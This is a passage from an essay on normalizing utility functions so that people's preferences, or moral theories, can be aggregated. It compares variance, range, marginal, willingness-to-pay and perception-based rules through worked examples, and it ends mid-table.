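It is weaker in another respect, because variance normalization needs a measure over options: averages and variances depend on how much weight each option gets. For a single deliberator, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest using that person's prior credences about which options will arise, meaning their degrees of belief before any evidence. Different people may have different priors. They reply that adding up people's preferences requires common probabilities anyway, since a group whose members disagree about probabilities can't in general both follow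 expected utility and respect the Pareto principle. This seems right, but it helps less than it appears to. Evidence can bring people to agree on the chance of rain in the park, but priors come before all evidence, so there may be nothing to bring people's priors into agreement.

### Lopsided preferences and outliers

Suppose a group is choosing among ten restaurants. Ann likes nine of them equally and can't stand the tenth, so her utilities are nine 1s and a 0. Bob loves one and doesn't care about the rest, so his are one 1 and nine 0s. The three authors call functions like Ann's top-heavy and those like Bob's bottom-heavy. They think an equal say requires Ann's aversion and Bob's enthusiasm to count the same, because each function is the other turned upside down.

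Max-mean normalization fails this test. Ann's average utility is 0.9, so her best option is only 0.1 above her average, while Bob's best option is 0.9 above his. Dividing by these gaps increases the strength of Ann's aversion to 10 and that of Bob's enthusiasm to only 1.1, which favours Ann by a factor of nine. Mean-min normalization favours Bob by the same factor. The range, the standard deviation and the two other measures of spread treat Ann and Bob alike.

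Max-mean does have a rationale, though. If the group picked a restaurant at random, Ann would almost certainly be happy and Bob would almost certainly not get his favourite, so Ann would gain very little from choosing the restaurant herself and Bob would gain a lot from choosing it himself. Max-mean counts these two gains equally. The forum post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* is sympathetic to this idea of giving every utility function an equal chance to move the outcome away from a random policy and towards what it favours, but concedes that it's unclear what a random policy is. The mirror-image test doesn't show that this kind of equality is incoherent, only that anyone who accepts it must weight a rare aversion more heavily than an equally rare enthusiasm, and it's hard to think of a reason for doing so.

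Range normalization works poorly for a different pair of people, Carol and Dan. Out of a hundred options, Carol assigns utility 1 to the fifty she finds acceptable and 0 to the fifty she doesn't. Dan assigns 1 to one wonderful option, 0 to one dreadful option, and close to 1/2 to the other ninety-eight. Both have a range of 1. In a typical decision between an option Carol accepts and one she doesn't, her utilities differ by 1 while Dan's hardly differ, so Carol nearly always gets her way.

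Carol's standard deviation is 0.5 and Dan's is about 0.07, so variance normalization makes Dan's range about seven times as large as Carol's. Using the mean absolute difference makes it about twenty-five times as large, and using deviation from the median makes it about fifty times as large. All three change the ranges in the direction that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think is right, but these writers don't think intuition can decide between the three. In the examples they draw, variance and the mean absolute difference give very similar results, but the differences are large for Carol and Dan.

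Reducing Carol's influence on ordinary decisions also has a drawback. In the rare cases when Dan's wonderful option is available, variance normalization gives his wish for it three and a half times the weight of Carol's wishes. Someone who thinks each person should have about the same influence on every decision will find that unfair.

### Sophie and the murderer

One case against range normalization involves Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying.

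Suppose a happy life counts as +1 and a life of agony as −1, so that the utilitarian scale spans twenty billion units. Saving a family of four is worth 4 units, or one five-billionth of the range, which gives about 0.0000000002 when multiplied by Sophie's credence of 0.99. Under the absolutist theory, lying is as bad as anything can be, so the whole range is at stake, which gives 0.01 when multiplied by her credence of 0.01. Telling the murderer the truth is therefore favored by a factor of about fifty million, and, as the authors point out, it would still be favored if Sophie's credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

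The same thing can happen in a group. If ninety-nine people have scales that run from catastrophe to utopia and one person sorts everything into permitted and forbidden, that person can decide nearly every ordinary question. The problem arises when the scales are normalized over every option that might ever come up. If they are normalized over only the lie and the truth, those two options span each theory's whole range, and the utilitarian view wins by 99 to 1.

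The paper doesn't work out what Sophie should do under variance normalization, and the answer depends heavily on the measure over options. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of the options by weight. The standard deviation of its values is then 1/2, so lying loses 2 normalized units, or 0.02 after multiplying by Sophie's credence in the theory. Saving the family gains 0.99 × 4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the utilitarian values. Sophie should therefore lie only if σ is below about 198 lives.

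If nearly all the weight falls on everyday options, σ could easily be that small. But if the two extremes, ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, each get a weight of one in a trillion, they alone make σ about 14,000. Sophie must then tell the truth, just as under range normalization. So the case is a good argument against normalizing by the range, but it supports normalizing by the standard deviation only if astronomically good and bad options get almost no weight.

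### Distance from indifference

The authors accept that cases like these are only suggestive, and they also offer two formal arguments. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) present informal versions of both in *Moral Uncertainty* and trace them to Cotton-Barratt's unpublished 2013 note, *Geometric Reasons for Normalising Variance to Aggregate Preferences*.

Someone who is indifferent between all the options can't affect the choice, so one might measure a person's say by how far their utility function is from indifference. Equalizing this distance has been described as giving everyone the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference.

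With two options, one can draw this on a sheet of graph paper. Let the horizontal position be a person's utility for the park and the vertical position their utility for the library. Ann is at the point (3, 0) and Bob at (0, 2). Every function that rates the two equally, such as (1, 1) or (5, 5), lies on the diagonal line through the origin. The point on the diagonal closest to Ann is (1.5, 1.5), and by Pythagoras' theorem her distance from it is

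√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.12.

The point on the diagonal closest to Bob is (1, 1), and his distance from it is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. Ann's standard deviation is 1.5 and Bob's is 1, and each person's distance from the diagonal is √2 times their standard deviation. Dividing each person's utilities by their own standard deviation puts Ann and Bob at the same distance from the diagonal, on opposite sides.

The same argument works for any number of options n, in n dimensions. The closest indifferent function is the constant c that minimizes (u(x₁) − c)² + … + (u(xₙ) − c)². This constant is the average of u's values, so the distance from u to it is √n times the standard deviation. The published proof omits the factor √n, but this doesn't affect the result because n is the same for everyone.

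Distance in a straight line is not the only kind of distance, however, and other kinds lead to other normalizations:

- *Sum of the absolute differences*, like the distance a taxi covers on a grid of streets. The closest constant is now the median. If more options lay above c than below it, raising c would shorten more gaps than it lengthened. The distance is n times the mean absolute deviation from the median.
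- *Largest single difference*. The closest constant is halfway between the best and worst options, and the distance is half the range.

So the argument supports variance normalization, deviation from the median or range normalization, depending on how one measures distance. It counts against max-mean and mean-min, because turning a function upside down doesn't change its distance from indifference. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they don't think the argument is enough to establish variance normalization. They favour straight-line distance because it is the only one in a family of distances that treats every direction in the space alike, but they add that mathematical taste may vary.

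The choice of distance measure can change which of two people counts as further from indifference. If one person's utilities for four options are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and another's are 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71, both are the same straight-line distance from indifference. The second person is further away by the sum of the absolute differences, but the first is further away by the largest difference. The idea of an equal say doesn't determine which measure is right.

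The authors suggest that a theory gains influence if it singles out two options as better than the rest instead of one. With four or more options, singling out the second increases the straight-line distance and the sum of the differences, but not the largest difference. Anyone who agrees has a reason to reject the range, but not to prefer variance to deviation from the median.

Other distances are possible too. One could measure the distance between two functions by subtracting one from the other and taking the mean absolute difference of the result. A function's distance from indifference would then be its own mean absolute difference. Many other measures of spread can serve as distances in the same way. I would therefore be surprised if geometry could settle which measure of spread is right, since asking which distance is right is close to asking the same question.

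### The chance of tipping a decision

The other formal argument is adapted from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that their vote decides the election if every combination of the others' votes is equally likely. To apply this to utilities, let S be everyone else's combined normalized function, before anyone knows what the others want. If one more function T gets a tiny share p of the total weight, the group maximizes (1 − p)S + pT.

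Suppose the library leads the park in S, but T favours the park. The park overtakes the library if the library's lead in S is smaller than

p/(1 − p) × (T(park) − T(library)).

When p is tiny, this is roughly p times the gap in T. If small leads of different sizes are about equally likely, the chance that the lead is small enough is proportional to the gap. So someone who favours the park by twice as much is twice as likely to tip the decision.

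As p shrinks, near-ties between three or more leading options become rare enough to ignore, so only near-ties between pairs matter. Averaged over all pairs of options, a person's chance of tipping a decision is proportional to the average gap between their utilities for two options. Giving everyone the same chance therefore means equalizing the mean absolute difference of their utilities.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it more natural to count both the chance of tipping a decision and the benefit of doing so. A utilitarian cares much less about getting their way when the choice is whether to prick someone with a pin than when a million lives depend on it. For each pair of options, the expected benefit is the chance of tipping the decision times the gap in utility between the options. Since the chance is proportional to the gap, the expected benefit is proportional to the gap squared.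 The average squared gap between two options is twice the variance, so giving everybody the same expected benefit means equalizing the variance.

On the zero-one scale, Ann's utilities for the park, the pool and the library are 1, 2/3 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 1/2 and 1. The gaps between pairs of options add up to 2 for each person, so they have the same chance of changing a decision. The squared gaps add up to about 1.56 for Ann and 1.5 for Bob, so Ann can expect to benefit slightly more. Variance normalization removes this advantage.

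The argument could be circular, because comparing Ann's benefit with Bob's takes a common unit, which the normalization was supposed to provide. The proof avoids this by measuring benefits in the normalized utilities themselves, and variance normalization is the only rule that then gives everyone the same expected benefit. The authors say this choice of unit doesn't sound like a strong constraint, but it affects the result. If one measured each person's benefit as a fraction of the gap between their best and worst options, the same calculation would require dividing each person's utilities by the ratio of their variance to that gap, which is a different rule.

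The theorem also depends on assumptions about what the others might want and which menus might come up. Two are technical. The probabilities for S must be smooth, with no lumps at particular values, and the chance of tipping a decision must not grow too fast relative to p. The other three express ignorance:

- *Symmetry between options*: swapping the labels of the options doesn't change any probability, so no option is more likely than another to be popular.
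- *No exclusions*: the probability density for the others' combined utilities is above zero almost everywhere.
- *Independent menus*: whether an option is on the menu doesn't depend on which other options are.

Symmetry is plausible only for someone who knows nothing about the others' preferences. Suppose the town could also build a rubbish dump next to the school, which nobody wants. The dump has no chance of winning, so Ann's strong dislike of it is never needed to defeat it. But that dislike still adds to her standard deviation and so reduces her influence over the park and the library. If Bob dislikes the dump only mildly, he keeps more of his influence. Once people know roughly what the others want, equal variance no longer gives them equal power.

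The options on a real menu aren't drawn independently either, since restaurants compete with other restaurants rather than with peace treaties. If the large gaps in utility are mostly between options that never appear together, they have little effect on anyone's power. Each pair would then have to be weighted by the chance that both options are on the same menu, and the result would no longer be the ordinary variance.

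The argument suits people better than theories in one way, since a single voter in a large electorate has a tiny share of the weight. But it covers only the effect of a tiny share. Ann and Bob each have half the weight in a group of two, and Sophie has 99% credence in utilitarianism, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an equal say in either case.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively conclude that variance normalization is the best of the statistical methods because it is the only one that both formal arguments can support. This gives it some support, but each argument leads to variance only after a further choice, straight-line distance in one case and benefit over chance in the other. The authors defend both choices mainly as the more natural ones.

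### Duplicates, measures and plans

Variance normalization is also sensitive to how one counts options. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, one theory gives four options 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another gives them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. If the last option is counted as two options that differ in no way that matters, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses about 5% of its weight relative to the first. Range normalization doesn't have this problem, because repeating a number doesn't change the highest or the lowest.

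The book's solution is the measure over options. If the original option had a weight of 1/4 and its two versions get 1/8 each, both variances stay at 54. A measure also lets us normalize some functions that have no best or no worst option. If the utilities are 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the range is infinite but the variance is 2. This doesn't always work, because with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on and the same weights, even the average is infinite.

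Critics have asked where the measure comes from. Tarsney (2019) discusses the same problem of counting options for the Borda rule, a voting method that MacAskill had proposed for theories that only rank options, and had also defended with a measure. Pivato (2022), reviewing the book in *Moral Uncertainty, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord*, objects that the book does not justify the measure. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, agrees, calls the measure ad hoc, and adds that it solves only half of the problem. Splitting the weight works when one option turns out to be two, but if a menu gains a real duplicate of an existing option, the two together have more weight than the original had alone, and the variance can still change.

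Gustafsson's main objection is that variance normalization can lead to plans that are worse according to every theory you take seriously. Suppose you have 50% credence in each of two theories, A and B, and are about to read an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 60%. If it favours A, you will choose between a bold option, worth 5 according to A and 1 according to B, and a compromise worth 4 according to both. If it favours B, you will face the same choice with the 5 and the 1 swapped.

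With only two options, variance normalization favors the more credible theory, so you will take the bold option either way. Before you read the argument, the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whether A or B is true. Always taking the compromise would be worth 4 under both theories.

Groups of people can have the same problem. Suppose three friends vote on three proposals, each of which raises the utility of two friends by 1 and lowers the third's by 3, with a different friend losing each time. If we normalize each friend's utilities separately for each yes-or-no vote, every proposal passes by two to one, and all three friends end up worse off by 1.

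Using the same scale for every decision avoids this, but that scale has to cover options beyond those on the menu, so it needs the measure that Pivato and Gustafsson find unjustified. Range normalization does not solve the problem. If each menu sets the scale, Gustafsson's example is an objection to range normalization too. If all possible options set the scale, theories without a best or worst option have no range to divide by.

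## What if a small common gain counts the same for everyone?

In marginal normalization, we choose a good that everyone values, such as money, and a reference amount z of it. We then scale each person's utilities so that a little more of the good, starting from z, adds the same amount to everyone's utility. Because the method uses only this one reference point, it doesn't require a measure over options or a best and a worst option.

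If u(c) is a person's utility from an amount c of the good, their marginal utility at z is the derivative u′(z), the rate at which u rises there. Marginal normalization divides u by u′(z), so each person's weight is 1/u′(z). Starting from au + b instead of u makes no difference, because au + b rises a times as fast and the division cancels the a. The small gain here is in the good itself, unlike the small gain in voting weight that led to variance normalization.

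### Equal slopes at the poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose consumption as the good and a poverty line as the reference point. They were surprised not to find the idea in earlier work.

Suppose Ann's and Bob's marginal utility at consumption c is (c/z) to the power −g, where z is the poverty line and g measures risk aversion. Ann's g is 1. At any level of consumption, she is indifferent between keeping what she has and a coin toss that either halves or doubles it. Bob's g is 3, and he would give up 31% of his consumption to avoid the same toss. Both marginal utilities are 1 at the line, so they are already normalized. Fleurbaey and Zuber also set everyone's utility at the line to the same level, here 0, which makes the full formula (u(c) − u(z))/u′(z). With utility measured in multiples of z, the numbers are:

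| Consumption | z/2 | z | 2z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's marginal utility | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bob's marginal utility | 8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Ann's utility | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Bob's utility | −1.5 | 0 | 0.375 |

A risk-averse person's marginal utility falls as consumption rises, so everyone below the line has a marginal utility above 1 and everyone above it has one below 1. An extra dollar therefore always does more good for someone below the line than for someone above it. Among people at the same income below the line, the more risk-averse have priority, while at any given income above it, the less risk-averse do. The zero-one rule has no such pattern, because who has priority at a given income depends on the exact shapes of people's utility curves.

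Marginal normalization is nevertheless the limit of a zero-one rule as its two fixed points converge. Suppose we give everyone 0 at the poverty line, z, and 1 at a somewhat higher consumption, z + h. Each person's scale is then the gap u(z + h) − u(z). Dividing everyone's gap by the same h leaves their relative weights unchanged and turns the gap into the average slope of the curve between the two points. As h shrinks, this average approaches u′(z), the scale used in marginal normalization. For the functions in the table, Bob's utilities get 1.85 times the weight of Ann's when the upper point is 2z, 1.10 times when it is 1.1z, and 1.01 times when it is 1.01z.

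### Transfers from rich to poor

Fleurbaey and Zuber's main argument for the rule rests on a weak form of the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle. Under their version, society is never worse off when someone above the line gives money to someone below it, provided both stay on their own side, there is no risk, and nothing changes for anyone else. They prove that if nobody is risk-loving and Harsanyi's conditions hold, a group satisfies the principle exactly when it weights people by 1/u′(z).

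The argument starts from Harsanyi's conditions, which make the group maximize a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose Ann's weighted marginal utility at the line were higher than Bob's. Since marginal utility changes continuously, a dollar would still add more to the total in Ann's hands than in Bob's if Ann were slightly above the line and Bob slightly below it. A small transfer from Ann to Bob would then lower the total. So their weighted marginal utilities at the line must be equal. The argument fails for people who love risk, because their marginal utility can be very large when they are rich.

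Fleurbaey and Zuber's rule does not count every transfer from a richer to a poorer person as an improvement. If Ann has 3z and Bob has 2z, their marginal utilities are 1/3 and 1/8, so moving a dollar from Ann to Bob lowers the total. Other weights would only make the problem occur in other cases. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that requiring every such transfer to be an improvement conflicts with the Pareto principle under risk whenever two people have utility functions of different shapes, and they conclude that their rule is as fair as a rule can be without giving up that principle.

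But the result depends on a sharp line. Someone might be sure only that money should go from people above 12,000 dollars to people below 8,000. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that the reference point could then lie anywhere between the two limits and differ from person to person. Bob's weight relative to Ann's could therefore vary by a factor of about five.

### Risk aversion as a burden

The other argument compares societies with different members. It has two premises besides the Pareto principle. First, there is a critical level of consumption such that, if everyone is at that level, adding another person at it makes society neither better nor worse. Second, if everyone in a society faces the same risk to their income, replacing one member with someone more risk-averse never makes society better. Fleurbaey and Zuber reason that more risk-averse people would pay more to avoid the risk, so it is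 a heavier burden on them.

From these premises they derive the full formula, with the critical level as z. The critical level forces everyone's curve through the same point. If two curves crossed there at different slopes, the more risk-averse person's curve would be higher on one side, and society would do better with that person than with the other. The more risk-averse person's curve is lower on both sides only if the curves touch without crossing, as Ann's and Bob's do in the table. This argument works even if some people love risk.

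One might prefer to treat risk aversion as neutral, so that people facing the same risk always have the same expected utility. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that no scaling of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities can achieve this. Still, the reason they give for their rule doesn't fully justify it, because the rule makes Bob worse off than Ann even when both consume 2z for certain.

The two arguments also probably cannot use the same line. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe the critical level as something like a subsistence level below which life is not worth living. Governments usually set poverty lines much higher. If the reference point is the critical level, the rule does not guarantee priority to people who are poor by ordinary standards but whose lives are well worth living.

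### When there is enough for everyone, and when there isn't

Suppose a planner divides a fixed amount between Ann and Bob to maximize their total utility. If the amount averages z per person, both get z. If it averages z/2, Ann gets 0.32z and Bob gets 0.68z. If it averages 2z, Ann gets 2.62z and Bob gets 1.38z.

Fleurbaey and Zuber prove the general pattern for any number of risk-averse people. When there aren't enough resources to lift everyone above the line, nobody ends up above it, and the more risk-averse get more. When there are enough, nobody ends up below it, and the more risk-averse get less.

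They show that no such limits hold when each person's utility is set to 0 at no consumption and 1 at either the largest possible amount or a poverty line. For some combinations of preferences, one person gets nearly everything and the others nearly nothing, even though there is enough to end poverty. Their example uses people whose aversion to risking a fixed sum doesn't change as they get richer. If one of two such people is 99 times as risk-averse as the other, and both are sufficiently risk-averse, the zero-one rule gives the bolder one about 99% of the total. Marginal normalization, which gives their utilities equal slopes at the poverty line z, gives the bolder person 2.98z and the more cautious one 1.02z when the average is 2z. It prevents poverty here but does little about inequality above the line.

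The pattern has awkward results in health policy. Some evidence suggests that chronic illness makes people more risk-averse about money. If it does, the rule recommends covering only part of the health costs of sick people above the poverty line, and more than fully compensating those below it. Fleurbaey and Zuber admit that it seems harsh to take money from people because they are ill. They reply that any utilitarian rule may do this at high incomes, since a more risk-averse person's marginal utility is often lower there whatever the scale. They add that their scale gives society a reason to prevent an illness that makes people more risk-averse, because the illness lowers their utility, whereas the zero-one rule can count it as a gain.

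### Choosing the line and the good

Fleurbaey and Zuber don't say where the line should be, and the choice can greatly affect the weights. Doubling the line divides Bob's marginal utility at the line by eight and Ann's by two, so Bob's weight relative to Ann's quadruples.

The choice of which good counts the same for everyone can change people's relative weights. Suppose Ann would work an extra hour for 10 dollars, and Bob only for 40. If a dollar counts the same for both, an hour of free time counts four times as much for Bob. If an hour counts the same for both, a dollar counts four times as much for Ann. Switching goods changes two people's relative weights by the ratio of the rates at which they would trade one good for the other.

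The choice of which gain counts equally can change the result enormously when the functions represent moral views instead of people. Someone might give equal credence to two views, one on which a human life is worth as much as a chicken's and another on which it is worth a million times as much. Averaging the views makes a human worth about two chickens if a human life counts the same on both, but about 500,000 chickens if a chicken's life does.

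Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest combining all the goods that matter into one measure. The measure must agree with each person's own preferences among the goods, and a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person, as judged by the measure, must be morally appealing. This seems a sensible way to avoid treating money as more important than time. But more than one measure meets these conditions, and using one to decide who is better off already involves comparing people.

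A monk who barely cares about money gets almost no marginal utility from it, so dividing by that marginal utility gives his other wishes enormous weight. If he doesn't care about money at all, the rule would divide by zero. Fleurbaey and Zuber assume that everyone always wants more consumption, which excludes the second case but not the first.

### A dollar is a dollar

Economists who weigh a project's costs and benefits in money use each person's own present income as the reference point. They divide the utility a person gets from a small benefit by that person's marginal utility of money at that income, which gives the amount the person would pay for the benefit. They then add up these amounts.

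Suppose Ann earns 10,000 dollars and Bob 100,000, and both now have the same logarithmic utility function, so marginal utility is 1 divided by income. The rule multiplies Ann's utilities by 10,000 and Bob's by 100,000, which gives Bob ten times Ann's weight. If the park would be as good for Ann as a 1% raise, and the library as good for Bob as a 1% raise, Ann would pay about 100 dollars for the park and Bob about 1,000 for the library, so the rule strongly favors the library. With a common poverty line, the two benefits would count the same.

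At present incomes, a dollar adds the same amount to the total whoever gets it, so no small transfer from rich to poor can raise the total. In this sense the rule treats the existing distribution of income as right. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, objects that a wealthy minority can literally buy the policy it prefers.

The same weights also describe market outcomes. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) starts from Negishi's 1960 result that the outcome of a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, where each person's weight is one divided by their marginal utility of income. If utilities are logarithmic and everyone is equally sensitive to at least one good, the weights are proportional to how much of that good each person has. If the good is money saved for one's children,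 the principle is "one dollar, one vote". Argenziano and Gilboa attribute this inequality to what people owned before they traded, not to the market, but they think it explains some of the moral unease about markets. Climate economists sometimes choose Negishi's weights because equal weights would call for an immediate transfer of wealth from rich regions to poor ones, whatever happened to the climate.

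Some economists have tried to avoid comparing people's utility by asking only whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers and still gain. David Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, replies that this test gives almost exactly the same answers as adding up dollars. Since the winners don't actually pay the compensation, justifying the test still requires comparing people's utility, but the comparison is less obvious.

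The best defence of counting dollars equally is that governments can redistribute through taxes instead. Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist and utilitarian, gives the example of a project that costs the poor 5 million dollars and benefits the rich by 8 million. The poor may well lose more utility than the rich gain. Ng would approve the project anyway and raise taxes on the rich by 7 million, of which 6 million reaches the poor, so that both groups end up 1 million ahead. Higher taxes discourage work, but Ng argues that rejecting projects because they benefit the rich also discourages work, and loses the benefits of the projects as well.

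This argument supports separating two decisions, but it works only if the second one is actually made. Without the taxes, the poor are 5 million worse off. Ng accepts that deciding how much to redistribute still requires comparing people's utilities, so the dollar can't be the scale for that decision.

### The smallest difference a person can notice

The small common unit can also be based on people's perception instead of on a good. Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), proposed as a first principle that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

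Psychologists define a just noticeable difference as the smallest change a person can detect with a given probability, usually 75%. In 1956 Duncan Luce applied the idea to preferences, using the example of sugar in coffee. Nobody can taste one extra grain, so if indifference carried over from each cup to the next, a person would have to be indifferent between no sugar and a cupful. Luce instead represented a person's preferences by a utility function u and a threshold δ. The person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) exceeds δ.

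Dividing each person's utilities by their threshold δ makes one noticeable step worth 1 to everyone. The result doesn't depend on the original scale, because doubling someone's utilities also doubles δ. The expected-utility axioms leave out these thresholds, since they assume people can tell any two options apart. Two travellers with the same idealized utility function could still notice different numbers of steps between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

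In many everyday cases the results seem right. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine two colleagues who both want the only reserved parking space, one of whom uses a wheelchair. Having to park further away and climb two steps makes a noticeable difference only to the colleague in the wheelchair. The unit also favours the poor over the rich. According to Weber's law, a rule of thumb from the psychology of perception, the smallest change a person notices is a fixed percentage of the starting amount. If this holds for income and the percentage is 1%, the smallest change Ann notices is 100 dollars, while Bob's is 1,000. A dollar then counts ten times as much for Ann as for Bob, whereas under willingness to pay it counts the same for both.

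Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive Edgeworth's proposal from a single condition called Consistency. Suppose two allocations differ only in what Ann gets. Consistency requires society to prefer one to the other if, and only if, Ann does. Society has a utility function and a threshold of its own, δ₀, and the theorem says that its utility for an allocation x is

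u₀(x) = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁(x₁) + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ(xₙ),

where c is a constant and xᵢ is what person i gets. The formula is exact only among allocations that are a whole number of noticeable steps apart for each person. In between, social utility still rises with each person's utility, but it needn't be a sum.

If Ann gains slightly more than one noticeable step, society must notice, and if she gains slightly less, it must not. So a gain of exactly one step for Ann must raise social utility by exactly δ₀, whatever the others have. The same is true of Bob, so each step by either of them adds δ₀, which is why social utility is a sum.

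Most of this follows from the "only if" half of the condition. Without it, society could notice changes in Ann's situation that are too small for Ann to notice, and could give her twice Bob's weight. Argenziano and Gilboa think it natural that society should be no more sensitive than the person affected, but they acknowledge that matching society's threshold to everyone's own implicitly compares people's noticeable differences. The condition makes one step for Ann worth one step for Bob, even though it doesn't mention equality between people.

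Ng had derived the same rule in 1975 from a different condition, that society should prefer a change if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the opposite. In a group of two, this lets society take a cent from Bob, who doesn't notice the loss, and give it to Ann, who notices the gain. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this feels like deception. Ng replies that such a transfer is an improvement if it does no other harm, and that it would also count as one under Argenziano and Gilboa's own sum of utilities.

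Ng also points out that Consistency makes sense only if people care about nothing but their own private goods. A park is a public good that affects both Ann and Bob, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover their choice. Ng suggests holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their possessions. The proof still works, but the weights can then no longer be found from ordinary data about what consumers buy alone. Being able to find them that way was the theorem's main attraction for Argenziano and Gilboa.

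The unit gives more weight to people with finer perception, which is harder to accept when that perception comes from privilege. Suppose a connoisseur and a novice are splitting two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. The connoisseur notices many steps between them and the novice hardly any, so the rule gives the excellent bottle to the connoisseur, who may have a refined taste only because they were rich enough to drink good wine.

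Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the novice could learn. In their two-period model, drinking good wine now increases the number of differences a person notices later, so it can be worth giving the novice some at first. The case for this is stronger the longer both people will live. But it helps only people who can acquire the taste. In the same model, a novice who can't learn still gets less of the good wine, and someone whose senses have dulled with age would permanently count for less when utilities are combined.

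The 75% threshold is a convention too. Ann might need a change half as large as Bob's to be right 75% of the time, but one nearly as large as his to be right 95% of the time. Her weight would then depend on which threshold the psychologist had chosen.

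## How do the schemes lead to different collective choices?

Every normalization ends in a weight for each person, so one can compare the rules by applying them all to the same small group. Ana and Ben have to agree on one of five options:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

This example uses numbers chosen to make the rules disagree. Each row is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, so Ana and Ben don't necessarily care equally even though both rows run from 0 to 10.

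Range normalization divides both rows by 10, which leaves the options in the order of their raw sums. B wins with 15, ahead of A and C with 14 each, E with 5 and D with 0.

For variance normalization, Ana's average is 4.6 and her squared deviations from it add up to 91.2, so her variance is 18.24 and her standard deviation is 4.27. Ben's average is 5, his squared deviations add up to 52, and his standard deviation is 3.22. A scores 10/4.27 + 4/3.22 = 3.58, B scores 3.97 and C scores 4.04, so C wins narrowly.

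Marginal normalization depends on how much a small amount of some common good is worth to Ana and Ben, which the table doesn't show. Suppose one unit of it adds 0.1 to Ana's utility and 0.4 to Ben's. Making that unit count equally for both multiplies Ana's utilities by four relative to Ben's, and A wins. If the unit instead adds 0.4 to Ana's utility and 0.1 to Ben's, C wins.

Let r be Ana's weight divided by Ben's. Each option's total, in Ben's units, is then r times Ana's utility plus Ben's:

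| Rule | Ana's scale | Ben's scale | r | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1 | 14 | 15 | 14 | B |
| Max-mean | 5.4 | 5 | 0.93 | 13.26 | 14.33 | 13.70 | B |
| Mean-min | 4.6 | 5 | 1.09 | 14.87 | 15.78 | 14.35 | B |
| Standard deviation | 4.27 | 3.22 | 0.76 | 11.55 | 12.80 | 13.02 | C |
| Mean absolute difference | 4.64 | 3.52 | 0.76 | 11.59 | 12.83 | 13.03 | C |
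| Deviation from the median | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.63 | 10.32 | 11.68 | 12.53 | C |
| Marginal | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 44 | 42 | 26 | A |
| Marginal, values swapped | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 8.25 | 11 | C |

Moving from B to A gives Ana 1 unit and takes 2 from Ben, so it raises the total only if r, the value of one of Ana's units measured in Ben's, is above 2. Moving from C to B gives Ana 5 units and takes 4 from Ben, so it raises the total only if r is above 0.8. A therefore has the highest total when r is above 2, B when r is between 0.8 and 2, and C when r is below 0.8. D and E are never chosen because B is better than either of them for both people, but they do affect the averages and spreads.

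Switching from one rule to another changes the choice exactly when it moves r across 0.8 or 2. Switching from range normalization to max-mean changes the weights by 7% and leaves the choice the same. Switching to variance normalization lowers r by a quarter, which changes the choice. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that under all the statistical rules, the weights change smoothly as people's utilities change, but the best choice can change abruptly. If r rose by 6% from its value under variance normalization, B would replace C, making Ana 5 units better off and Ben 4 units worse off.

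None of the six statistical rules gives a ratio near 2, the value at which A would win. Marginal normalization can give a ratio far above or below all of theirs because it uses different information. One commenter on the same post observed that the value of a dollar reflects only the slope of a utility function at one point, so two nearly identical functions can get very different weights, whereas the range is a property of the whole function. Another replied that diminishing returns tie the slope to the rest of the curve, and that most actual decisions concern small changes. In this example, nothing ties 0.1 and 0.4 to the ratings in the table, so the two kinds of information can imply different weights.

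### Which preferences gain weight

Most of the rules pick one change in outcome and give it the same value for everybody. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* describes this as a game in which people can pay, in units of their own utility, to switch from one outcome to another, such as from the worst option to the best. The rule then divides each person's utilities by the most that person would pay. Variance normalisation doesn't fit this description because it depends on squared utilities.

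Someone therefore gains weight under a rule if its standard switch is small for them compared with the gaps between the options really in contention. Four people with different preferences over ten options illustrate this. Each has a best option at 1 and a worst at 0, and the entries are their weights relative to the person whose utilities form two clusters:

| Utilities | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Standard deviation | Mean absolute difference | Deviation from the median |
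|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters: five 1s, five 0s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rare extremes: one 1, one 0, eight at 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
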